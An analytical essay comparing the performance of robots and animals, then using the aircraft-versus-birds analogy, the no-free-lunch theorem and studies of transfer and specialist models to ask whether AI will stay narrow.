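Signals travel thousands of times faster along a computer cable than along a nerve. Animals can't close this gap, because much faster nerves would be too thick to fit inside a leg. Brains have many more connections than the chips in this comparison, but animals also need their brains to find food and mates. Some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons, so good movement may not need a large brain.

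The parts of very small robots compare less well with those of animals. Electric motors lose much of their torque and power at the size of an insect, so engineers often use crystals that bend under a voltage instead. These crystals produce less torque than a cockroach's muscles.

### The argument by elimination

Burden and colleagues accept that some of these differences help animals. Fat increases range, for example, and touch sensors probably improve agility and robustness. But they argue that the parts explain too little of the gap, so most of it must come from how engineers put the parts together.

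Burden and colleagues imagine a cyborg that burns fat and has carbon-fibre bones, animal muscles and sensors all over its body. Computer cables carry its signals to a neural network as complex as a brain. The researchers doubt that engineers could make it run as well as an animal. They suspect that even a simulated runner with unbreakable bones, perfect motors and complete information about its surroundings would not match a real animal's agility or robustness. On this view, engineers have the parts but don't know how to combine and control them.

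Burden's team gives four reasons why this is difficult. One is the lack of metrics. Engineers are good at improving a number once someone has defined it, but agility and robustness have only a few narrow measures. The team considered a general metric based on every state a runner could reach in a given set of environments, but there is no practical way to compute it.

Trade-offs are another obstacle, because improving one part can make another work less well. Parts can also do something together that none of them can do alone, which Burden and colleagues call *emergence*. The spring in a robot's leg illustrates both. A highly geared motor is strong but too stiff for running. A spring between the gears and the limb lets the joint give way when the foot hits the ground and makes the force on the limb easier to control. The joint is then both strong and gentle, which one couldn't tell from the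 specifications of the motor or the spring.

Engineers usually have to build or simulate a combination to discover such effects, and the fourth obstacle is that there are too many combinations to try. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible versions. A computer that tested a million per second would need about 3 million years to test them all.

Burden and colleagues recommend building robots from "functional subunits", such as a complete joint with its own motor, spring, sensor and basic controller. Engineers can study the trade-offs within one joint more easily than in a whole robot. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* describes a small robot called CLARI that is built this way, with a motor, sensors and control circuit in each leg. This approach divides a robot according to the jobs a runner has to do, while the usual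 division into batteries, motors and computers is based mostly on which industries make the parts.

### Is control really a good part?

An argument by elimination works only if the comparison covers every other plausible explanation. Burden and colleagues say they chose representative examples instead of doing a true meta-analysis because they found no principled way to average such different animals and machines. Burden also acknowledges that the team may have used the wrong metrics for the parts, since good scores on those metrics don't predict good running.

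I think control is the main gap in the argument.

The metrics for control measure how fast the hardware carries signals and how many neurons and connections a network has, but not how well the program decides where to put each foot. The comparison of neural networks also covers only chips that imitate spiking neurons. Most robots use ordinary computers, which Burden says nobody has found a fair way to compare with brains.

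A robot with excellent hardware and a poor control program therefore scores well on every part and still falls over. One could call this a failure of integration, as Burden and colleagues do by including control in the problem of building a whole, or equally a bad part that the metrics missed. The cyborg thought experiment doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has taught the cyborg's brain-sized network to run and the result is only a guess.

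The distinction matters because better programs can improve existing robots, whereas a badly matched motor and leg need a new design. Ranger gives a little evidence that programs matter, since its cost of transport fell from 0.28 to 0.19 after its builders improved the controller, although the second figure comes from that 5-metre trial. Either way, the known limits of motors and materials don't explain most of the gap in agility and robustness. Fat does explain much of the animals' lead in range. Burden accepts this, but points out that the advantage disappears if the robot can refuel along the way.

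### A marathon on one charge

The four-legged robot RAIBO2 has since shown how much engineers can gain by designing the parts together. It completed a marathon in South Korea in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one charge, on a course with slopes of up to 18 degrees and stretches covered in slippery leaves (Lee, Youm and colleagues, *RAIBO2*, 2025). Its cost of transport was 0.25, compared with the 0.37 that Lee and colleagues give for people.

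Lee and colleagues began by measuring where the robot's energy went. Higher gearing reduces the current that the motors need, but it also makes the legs harder to move, so each foot loses more energy when it hits the ground. Standing taller also reduces the load on the motors, but the robot could not run stably at 3 metres per second with its legs more than 86% extended. They therefore adjusted the legs, motor circuits and control program together. They trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many movements and receives a score for each. The program scored higher when the robot followed commands and saved energy, partly by putting its feet down gently.

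This result is mainly evidence about range. RAIBO2 used 63% of its battery, from which Lee and colleagues calculate a range of 67 km, still far short of the distance a person's fat could fuel. Crossing hills and leaves is also modest evidence of robustness. But the robot couldn't see, people directed it, and Lee and colleagues say stairs or mountains would need a different approach.

RAIBO2 was also more than four times as fast as Ranger was on its long walk, handled rougher ground and had a slightly lower cost of transport. A legged robot can therefore be as efficient as Ranger and still cope with rough ground. Better technology may have made this combination possible, or the technology used in Ranger may already have allowed it.

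### Humanoid robots on the track

Two-legged robots have improved even faster in speed, which is part of agility. The winning robot in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026 a humanoid called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, ran the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control. A remote-controlled Honor robot took 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

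At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close*, 2026). It also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, compared with the human record of 43.03 (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026). Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports a standing high jump of 2.88 metres, which is also relevant to agility.

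These robots are faster than a person on a flat track, so a person no longer Pareto-dominates them. Burden and colleagues' broader claim may still hold, because people are slow for animals of their size. A cheetah runs much faster than Lightning, whose reported top speed is 14.5 metres per second (The Indian Express, *Faster than Usain Bolt*, 2026). Straight-line speed also doesn't measure turning, which is another part of agility.

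These races are weaker evidence about range. Shine's *Ready, set, robot! Beijing hosts world's first humanoid half marathon* reports that teams could swap batteries during the 2025 race, so a robot could finish without covering 21 km on one charge.

The robots still don't look robust. Only 6 of 21 finished the half-marathon in 2025, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Far fewer fell in 2026, but handlers could still pick up those that did, and Lightning needed help after a collision near the finish. In the 100-metre heats, Lightning and Tiangong Ultra both crashed into the mat meant to stop them, and Lightning left on a stretcher. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) quotes the roboticist Dennis Hong, who thinks a harder question is whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles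 and recover from mistakes.

Such rapid progress fits the idea that robots were making poor use of their parts, but doesn't prove it. Tiangong Ultra won the 2025 sprint in 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express, so it more than halved its time in a year. But teams changed their hardware as well as their programs. Honor, for instance, lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm between the half-marathon and the Games. A cleaner test would run old and new control programs on the same robot, on both a flat track and rough ground.

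### Why organs looked so much better than machines

Machines were far behind organs in the informal comparison, but Burden and colleagues found that engineered parts mostly perform as well as biological ones or better. These results are compatible because the two comparisons mostly measure different things.

The comparison of organs covered the energy a complete device uses and the energy needed to make it. Burden and colleagues compared the force, power or information that parts deliver, usually relative to their mass, and left out manufacture. A carbon-fibre strut can be six times as strong as bone for its density and still take far more energy to produce, and it can't heal. The machines differ too. Burden and colleagues considered only technology already in use in autonomous runners, which has to be light enough to carry. A dialysis machine stands on the floor, so its makers have much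 less reason to save weight.

Whole devices also include everything needed to make their parts useful. In the comparison of organs, an industrial robot arm weighs 20 kg and lifts 5 kg, while a human arm weighs 4 kg and lifts 20 kg. The human arm lifts 20 times as much per kilogram of its own weight, although motors can match muscle in torque. The robot arm's mass includes its frame, gears and casing, and it doesn't need to be light because it is bolted to a factory floor.

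The two comparisons do differ on how much energy movement takes. The comparison of organs put machines 100 times behind in locomotion, but RAIBO2 used less energy per unit of weight and distance than the human figure it was compared with. The 100-times estimate is therefore far too pessimistic for the best walking robots on roads.

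## The argument from aircraft to artificial minds

People have also used the fact that machines outperform animals in some ways but not others to predict how AI will develop. In June 2011, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the first group to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would quickly control a large share of the world. Yudkowsky thought it would, but Hanson disagreed. Readers of the forum LessWrong continued the argument in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). Among them was the blogger Alexander Kruel, who wrote there as XiXiDu and doubted that such an explosion was likely.

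Kruel pointed out that people reached the Moon soon after learning to fly, yet their aircraft were less sophisticated and less efficient than birds and insects. Engineers had produced "expert flight systems, no general flight systems". He thought AI might likewise reach human level soon after its invention and exceed it in some areas, but he saw no reason to think it would be especially fast or efficient, or able to take over the world shortly afterwards. In a longer post, *Why I Am Skeptical of an Intelligence Explosion*, he predicted that people would have to improve specialised programs step by step over long periods.

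Kruel was arguing against a sudden jump, but the same comparison can support the stronger claim that AI will stay narrow. That argument has three premises:

1. Engineered systems beat evolved ones on only a few requirements at a time.
2. Intelligence is a case of the same kind as flight.
3. General capability requires meeting many requirements together.

If all three hold, engineers will produce a collection of specialised AI systems and no general one.

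### What belongs to flight

Another commenter objected that aircraft are faster than birds and carry freight better. The biggest weaknesses of aircraft seemed to be that they can't repair or reproduce themselves, and the commenter didn't think those abilities were really part of flight. Kruel replied that he meant energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. When asked for figures, he said that harpy eagles can carry over 75% of their own weight, and that the cargo version of the Boeing 747 can weigh almost twice as much at take-off as it does empty.

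These figures favour the aircraft, which takes off with nearly its own weight in fuel and cargo. Its size makes this more impressive because, as a reader of Kruel's longer post explained, small things are stronger for their weight than large ones. If every length in an animal grows by a factor L, the cross-section of its muscles grows by L² but its weight grows by L³, so its strength relative to its weight falls by a factor of L. An ant that could lift 20 times its weight could lift only 2% of its weight if it were 1,000 times as long. When the comparison accounts for the mass each one moves, an airliner is more energy-efficient than a monarch butterfly but less so than an albatross. Kruel's best example is manoeuvrability, since an eagle can catch prey on a steep slope or under water.

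Leaving self-repair off the list is fair when comparing how well each flies, but less fair when asking whether engineers can build generalists, because it excludes many of the requirements that an aircraft fails.

But an aircraft's failures are only weak evidence about what engineers could do, since nobody has asked for an airliner that can perch. One reader of a later satire about birds and aircraft imagined a flying machine that drags a goat off a cliff and digests it to charge its battery. Engineers could presumably build something like it, but petrol and solar power are better energy sources. The premise that engineered systems outperform organisms on only a few requirements therefore partly reflects what customers want. Many customers do want one AI system for a wide range of jobs, so the lack of demand for perching airliners is a poor guide to AI.

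### The artificial dragonfly

Kruel also imagined engineers receiving the design of a perfect artificial dragonfly, except for the part about how it flies. He doubted that they could make it fly so well that it would take over the world of dragonflies, all else being equal.

He was probably right, but "all else being equal" limits the engineers to a dragonfly's size, weight and food supply. Aircraft designers never had to accept those limits, because they could build large machines that burn fuel. People have also wiped out local populations of dragonflies by draining ponds, which took no skill at flying. Similarly, an AI system doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts, and it might outcompete people at something other than what people do best.

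The thought experiment is a better reply to the view that Kruel was criticising, that a clever designer would overtake evolution on every requirement within weeks. A century of aircraft design has not produced a machine that outperforms a dragonfly on all of them.

### Is intelligence like flight?

A commenter discussing *Failure By Analogy*, a post about this kind of reasoning, suggested that the key question is how deep the similarities go. Evolution produced both flight and intelligence before engineers attempted either, but the two abilities differ in ways that matter to the argument.

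An aircraft with feet for perching has to carry them on every flight, and their weight reduces its range. A program that can translate and play chess doesn't have to run its chess calculations while it translates. However, it needs memory for both skills, and training it on one may make it worse at the other. Mental skills also overlap more than physical ones do. Feet don't help an aircraft carry freight, but a person who learns to read can use that skill in cooking, law and engine repair.

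A mind can also make up for abilities it lacks. People who run slowly can design a car, but flying well doesn't help a bird build a better wing. One reader made a similar point against Kruel, citing cars, trains and boats as cases where intelligence has the advantage over evolution.

Kruel gave a reason for expecting general minds to be less efficient than specialised programs. A program with a single ability can settle on the best way of doing one thing, while a general mind has to stay flexible, and he suspected that the noise in human thinking is part of that flexibility. On this view, an ability would become much less efficient if it were moved from a separate tool into a general agent. The trade-off is plausible, but he offered no measurements of it.

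He also asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, and the same algorithm learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each game. The algorithm was a general method for producing specialists, a possibility neither side of the 2011 argument had described.

The premise that general capability requires meeting many requirements together is true in a weak sense, because a general system has to do many things, though not everything that people do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that a single number can measure it without arbitrary choices. On this view, a very capable system may fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and those failures alone don't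 show that it lacks general intelligence. The definition leaves open how many failures it takes before the range is no longer broad, which a critic would still want to know.

### Birds who dismiss aircraft

Two satires reverse the comparison. *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, published by the webcomic Dresden Codak in 2010, is written as an essay by a puffin professor who thinks artificial flight is fantasy. The professor defines true flight as powered movement through the air with flapping, feathered wings, which excludes bats and insects. A machine would have to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it was a bird. Even a perfect copy of a wing might not count, because the essence of flight could lie deeper, perhaps in the cells.

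In 2022, the writer Alexey Guzey published a similar essay, parts of which came from the language model GPT-3. Its narrator complains that no aircraft can throw a goat off a cliff like an eagle, push rival eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick, or hold steady in violent wind like a hummingbird. The narrator concludes that aircraft are decades away from taking most bird jobs, such as hunting and carrying messages, and that at worst pigeons can retrain as supervisors of aircraft.

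Many of the narrator's complaints about aircraft are fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel even though they can't hunt goats. A machine needs to meet only the requirements of the jobs people give it, and those jobs can be very important even if the machine fails most of the tests its natural counterpart would pass. One reader of Guzey's essay applied this to language models, suggesting that they might do many of the most important kinds of mental work while remaining worse than people at motor control or humour.

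The jokes work because readers know that aircraft succeeded, though. A bird who dismissed Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines would have been right for about 400 years. The satires show that listing the skills a technology lacks is a bad argument against it, but they aren't evidence that any particular technology will work.

A missing skill also matters more when many jobs need it than when none do. Nobody pays for egg-pushing, but an office assistant that often misreads instructions would be a problem. The puffin's definition is silly because feathers are irrelevant to travel.

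### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo criticised a common argument that the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that nobody will soon build AI capable of transforming the world. He replied that the brain would look this way even if such AI were easy to build.

He imagined that a simple neural network ten times the size of the brain, with ten times as much training, would be enough. Evolution would still have had good reasons not to build one:

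- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder.
- A childhood ten times as long would give predators and accidents many more chances, so instincts are safer than learning everything.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds intricate improvements at little extra cost.
- A capable brain without instincts might not pursue survival and reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may exist to direct its goals.

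Evolved things also tend to puzzle people when much simpler designs would work. Before the Wright brothers flew, observers watched buzzards glide without flapping and didn't understand how the birds stayed up.

Probability theory makes the argument precise. Let E be the observation that the brain is complex and efficient. The odds that AI is hard to build, after observing E, are

prior odds × P(E if AI is hard) / P(E if AI is easy).

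Suppose someone starts at even odds that AI is hard, and thinks E has a 99% chance if AI is hard and a 95% chance if it is easy. The ratio of these chances is 1.04, so the probability that AI is hard rises from 50% to about 51%. The brain's complexity would be strong evidence that AI is hard only if it would be surprising in a world where AI is easy, and Kokotajlo's list gives several reasons why it wouldn't be.

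This removes one argument that AI is hard, but does not show that AI is easy. The starting odds that AI is hard could still be high for other reasons.

### Engines and the first flight

Kokotajlo also offered some weak evidence that simple quantities can predict when a machine will match its biological counterpart. For flight, he thought the key quantity was an engine's power relative to its weight. For AI, he thought the key quantities were a neural network's size and training time, so a natural milestone would be a network as large as the brain, trained for a human lifetime. In 2021 the largest networks were about a thousandth the size of the brain.

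Kokotajlo formed the idea about engines before he had the data. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for steam and petrol engines, mostly from before 1910. Their power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and powered flight began at about the time engines matched bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed roughly 80 kg, or about 110 watts per kilogram. Burden and colleagues give 50 to 350 watts per kilogram for the muscles of running animals. According to Kokotajlo, fit people at their peak produce about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, which helps explain why nobody had flown by pedalling.

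The data omit many early engines because Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for them. Most of the steam figures divide an engine's power by the weight of a whole locomotive, which Kokotajlo guesses is about twice the engine's weight. The value for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks none of this would change the overall picture, since even a factor of two is small compared with the rise in engine power.

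From this he concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. One invention is limited evidence for that conclusion. Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main American rival, had an engine with nearly four times as much power per kilogram as theirs. His aircraft crashed at launch on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, and the Wrights flew nine days later. A powerful engine was clearly not enough without a sound airframe and a way to control the aircraft. But two teams with adequate engines made serious attempts within weeks of each other, as one would expect if engines had determined when the aeroplane was invented.

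Kokotajlo claims that more power helps engineers because it increases the number of designs that work, including crude ones, so they need fewer insights to find one. He expects larger networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way. However, he doesn't think that any design works if it is large enough. Da Vinci's machine would have failed even with an engine 100 times as powerful.

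He calls flight weak evidence and wanted to see whether other inventions followed the same pattern. AI Impacts planned to compare 32 such problems, which would have tested this.

### Two tests for a missing ability

Kokotajlo thinks an argument based on something the brain has and AI lacks could work. But he says anyone making it has to show that the property is necessary for the kind of AI in question, and that it would still be hard to get once networks are large enough and train for long enough.

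Energy efficiency is usually not necessary for a machine to be useful. Aircraft became useful while burning far more energy than birds, because people could supply the fuel. An AI system that needed 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain to do the same work would draw 20 kilowatts. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1 an hour, which is less than most wages, though chips, buildings and cooling would add to the cost. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post about how close the brain is to physical limits, argued that people can overcome limits on efficiency by using more material and energy. Efficiency may well be necessary for a robot that carries its own battery, because its energy supply is limited.

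A stronger argument concerns data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. In the best version Kokotajlo could sketch, transformative AI would have to do jobs such as running companies, leading armies, designing chips and writing papers on AI theory. These jobs offer few examples to learn from, so a slow learner would make many serious mistakes, and the world would change before it became competent. Larger networks learn more from the same data, but on the trend he sketched, they would still be less data-efficient than people after growing by a few more orders of magnitude. He said he had made these claims up because they sounded plausible, and that some of them seemed false.

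Language models still train on far more text than a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on limited text, allows up to 100 million words, roughly what a child may hear by the age of 13. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the models learned 119 languages and dialects and far more subjects than any child. Children also learn from sight and touch, and evolution has already shaped their brains.

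More recent work contradicts part of the sketch. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how much extra computing can make up for a lack of data. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, with a much stronger penalty against memorising than usual, and averaged the models' predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computing, this method would perform as well as a standard one with about five times the data. More computing therefore helps, though a factor of five is small compared with 270,000.

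A trained model can also learn new things from very little material. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A model's long training resembles evolution and childhood combined, and learning after that can be much quicker.

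Whether an AI needs to learn from as little data as a human does also depends on the job. Language models already write software and research papers after training on far more text than anyone could read, and Kokotajlo's examples included papers on AI theory. Practice is easy to provide in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers, but hard to provide in war or in running a company through a crisis that happens once.

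Copying a system can answer the objection that it learns too slowly, but not the objection that it makes serious mistakes while learning. Suppose a system needs 1,000 times as many attempts as a person to learn a task, but 10,000 copies practise at once and share everything they learn. The copies become competent in a tenth of the time a person needs, so the world has less time to change while they learn. But if each attempt has the same chance of a serious mistake, the copies make about 1,000 times as many such mistakes as the person.

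Most of the work that people want from AI doesn't require self-repair. If a chip fails, the operator can load a copy of the program onto another. But engineers still can't build machines that heal as animals do. According to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. An AI system that had to survive without people would need control of mines, power stations and chip factories, or robots that could run them. Kruel used this dependence as a separate argument against a rapid takeover, one that doesn't assume that AI is narrow.

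### Changing the surroundings to suit the machine

A specialist can also do a generalist's job if people change its surroundings to make the job easier. Wheels are worse than legs on rocks and in mud, so people built roads. An airliner can't land on a branch as a bird can, but people have built thousands of airports where it can land.

Adapting the environment to a machine is worthwhile when enough machines share the improvement. Suppose a warehouse can either flatten its floors for $1 million or buy robots with legs, which cost $50,000 more each than robots with wheels. Flattening the floors costs less if the warehouse needs more than 20 robots. A search-and-rescue team can't prepare the ground in advance because it doesn't know which building will collapse next, so it needs robots with legs.

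Offices can do the same for software. A company can put its records in a standard format, write down rules that employees used to know by heart, and add automatic checks for a program's common mistakes. A fairly narrow system may then do work that used to need a flexible person. But the system depends on those arrangements. An unusual invoice can stop it just as a closed runway stops an airliner, and the records need regular upkeep, as runways do.

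### A portfolio of specialists

The other way to manage without a generalist is to use many specialists. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this idea for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In what he called *comprehensive AI services*, each system performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can produce a specialist when a new kind of task comes up. This makes the collection general without requiring any one system to be.

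If Drexler is right, the argument from aircraft could be correct about each system and still mislead people about AI as a whole. Airlines, railways and ships together provide general transport without any single vehicle that does all three jobs. A set of specialists can even outperform a generalist, as with the two specialist designs that each score 10 at their own task while a generalist scores 4 at both.

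That example assumed that sending each job to the right machine took no resources. Kruel doubted that this would hold for AI, since expert systems that are excellent separately may not combine well. The robots that Burden and colleagues studied illustrate this problem, because excellent motors, frames and sensors did not make an excellent runner.

Handovers are one disadvantage of specialisation. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a generalist completes each one correctly 98% of the time. It finishes the whole job without an error in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of cases. Specialists get each step right 99.5% of the time, but a different one does each step, and some information gets lost at each handover.

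| Chance of an error at each handover | Specialists finish without an error | Generalist finishes without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 74% | 67% |
| 2% | 60% | 67% |

The specialists stop outperforming the generalist once about 1.5% of handovers go wrong, even though each specialist makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the generalist. The same handover error rate would hardly matter on a job with one step and one handover.

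Connecting specialists also takes work. If each pair exchanges information in its own way, n specialists need n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 45 for 10 specialists and 4,950 for 100. A common format reduces this to one connection per specialist, but it may leave out details that some of them need.

The hardest part to specialise is probably the coordinator. It has to understand what a customer wants, divide the job into tasks, choose a service for each and notice when the results don't fit together, which takes broad knowledge if the work is varied. People can do this, but they limit how fast the portfolio works. If an AI system does it, it already needs much of the breadth that the portfolio was supposed to make unnecessary. A coordinator doesn't have to be good at every task, though, just as a building contractor can hire an electrician without being able to wire a house.

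Specialist systems have other advantages that may make up for these drawbacks. An engineer can test a translation service more thoroughly than a general-purpose system, and can replace that service without retraining the other specialist systems.

### What the analogy can support

Aircraft are good evidence that a machine can be very useful while failing most of the tests its natural model would pass. They also make it reasonable to expect that AI will have uneven strengths and weaknesses and will depend on people and infrastructure for things organisms do for themselves, though all of this could be true of an AI that is not narrow.

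The history of flight can't show that AI will stay narrow, because engineers had little reason to build a general flyer and because skills in a program don't add weight as parts do in an aircraft. It is also weak evidence about how fast AI will progress. Kruel took slow progress towards an artificial dragonfly as a reason to expect slow progress in AI, but only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. Kokotajlo's engine example is somewhat better evidence about timing, but it is a single case, and he had to choose which quantity to measure.

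The premise most worth testing is Kruel's claim that an ability becomes less efficient inside a general mind. A direct test is to train one network on many tasks and another on just one of them, with the same training budget for each, and compare their performance on the shared task.

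## Whether general AI models pay for their generality

Kruel's claim that an ability becomes less efficient inside a general mind resembles the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. The theorem rules out a search method that is best on every possible problem. People sometimes cite it as proof that no AI can be good at everything, but it gives little reason to expect a general model to do worse than a specialist at any particular job.

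### What the no-free-lunch theorem covers

The theorem concerns search. There is a finite set X of options, a finite set Y of possible scores, and a function f that gives each option a score. A search algorithm checks options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores so far to decide what to check next. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) sets out, the theorem averages over all functions from X to Y and gives them equal weight. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of checks m and any sequence of scores s,

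Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

Each of three boxes either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0). A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds if at least one of them holds a coin. One searcher opens boxes 1 and 2, and another opens boxes 3 and 2.

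| Contents of boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Opens 1 and 2 | Opens 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | fails | fails |
| 001 | fails | succeeds |
| 010 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 011 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 100 | succeeds | fails |
| 101 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 110 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 111 | succeeds | succeeds |

Each searcher succeeds in six of the eight cases. So does a searcher who opens box 2 first and uses its contents to decide which box to open next. When all eight cases are equally likely, the contents of one box give no information about the others, so they can't help the searcher choose the next box.

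Now suppose the boxes stand on a slope and coins collect at the right-hand end, so every box to the right of a coin also holds one. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. Opening boxes 3 and 2 succeeds in three of these four cases, and opening boxes 1 and 2 succeeds in two.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms have the same average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the options of any problem in the set always produces a problem in the set. The sloping boxes don't satisfy this condition, because shuffling 001 can give 010, which is not in the set. Sets that satisfy it are very rare. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems do, and with ten boxes, 2,047 of about 10^308 do. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it. *No-Free-Lunch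 Theorems in the continuum* finds that if the options are real numbers instead of a finite list, ties disappear except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that an algorithm does well only if it is aligned with the problems it meets. Knowing that real problems have some structure is therefore not enough. If the boxes sloped the other way, opening 3 and 2 would be the worse choice.

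A version of the theorem for machine learning covers predictions on cases outside the training data. It implies that a scientist who chooses the learning method that does best on held-back data and one who chooses the method that does worst will do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose the worst method, which means that scientists already assume a great deal about what the world is like.

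The tie also applies to specialists. If a general model did every human job better than any specialist, the theorem implies that it would have to do worse on other problems, but those could all be patternless problems that nobody wants to solve. Whether learning chemistry makes a model worse at translation is a separate question that requires experiments.

### How one skill helps or harms another

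A neural network learns by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Let L_A be its error on task A and L_B its error on task B. A small training step on task A moves the parameters by −η∇L_A, where η is the step size, and changes the error on task B by about

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

In a network with two parameters, ∇L_A might be (2, 1). If ∇L_B is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so practising A also lowers the error on B by 3η. This is called *transfer*, and it happens when the tasks share useful features, such as grammar or arithmetic. If ∇L_B is (1, −3), the dot product is −1, and practising A raises the error on B by η, which is called *interference*. If the tasks depend on different parameters, the dot product is zero, and practising one does not affect the error on the other.

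Interference should be worse in a small network, because more tasks have to share the same parameters. While a model is training on both tasks, training on B can repair the damage that training on A does to its performance on B. If training on B stops, as it does when a company fine-tunes a finished model on one subject, nothing repairs that damage and the model can forget B.

Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook measured transfer and interference together in 2020. They trained language models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text of their own. Beyond 15 languages, performance fell, and average accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7. Larger networks recovered some of the loss. This comes close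 to testing Kruel's claim directly, and the result supports it for a network of fixed size.

In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues gave a language model with 7 billion parameters further training in programming or mathematics, and it got worse at everyday reasoning questions. A method that trains only a small number of added parameters caused less forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new subject.

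These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the losses may not carry over to the largest models. Buyers who want an AI programmer or doctor's assistant also face a different comparison, because they choose among finished systems that rarely had equal budgets.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist with a generalist. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, from o1, a general model that works through a problem in text before answering. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a search strategy designed by hand for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

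The strategy split each problem into subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each. It then ran the programs on 256 test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The later general model, o3, had no such strategy. OpenAI simulated contests on the website CodeForces, where a higher rating is better.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
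|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising OpenAI's o1 model for competitive programming raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, with about three quarters of the gain coming from the search strategy and the rest from training. The later general model o3 scored 510 points higher than the specialised version of o1.

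The IOI results were similar. At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of its fast one.

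This comparison shows that a year's work on a hand-built strategy can lose its value when the next general model comes out, but it is not a fair test of specialisation itself. o3 was trained with much more computing than o1, and the version that took the IOI problems had also learned from newer data. A specialist built from o3 might have done better still. o3's extra training also helped outside contests. In a standard test of fixing real software faults, its success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's.

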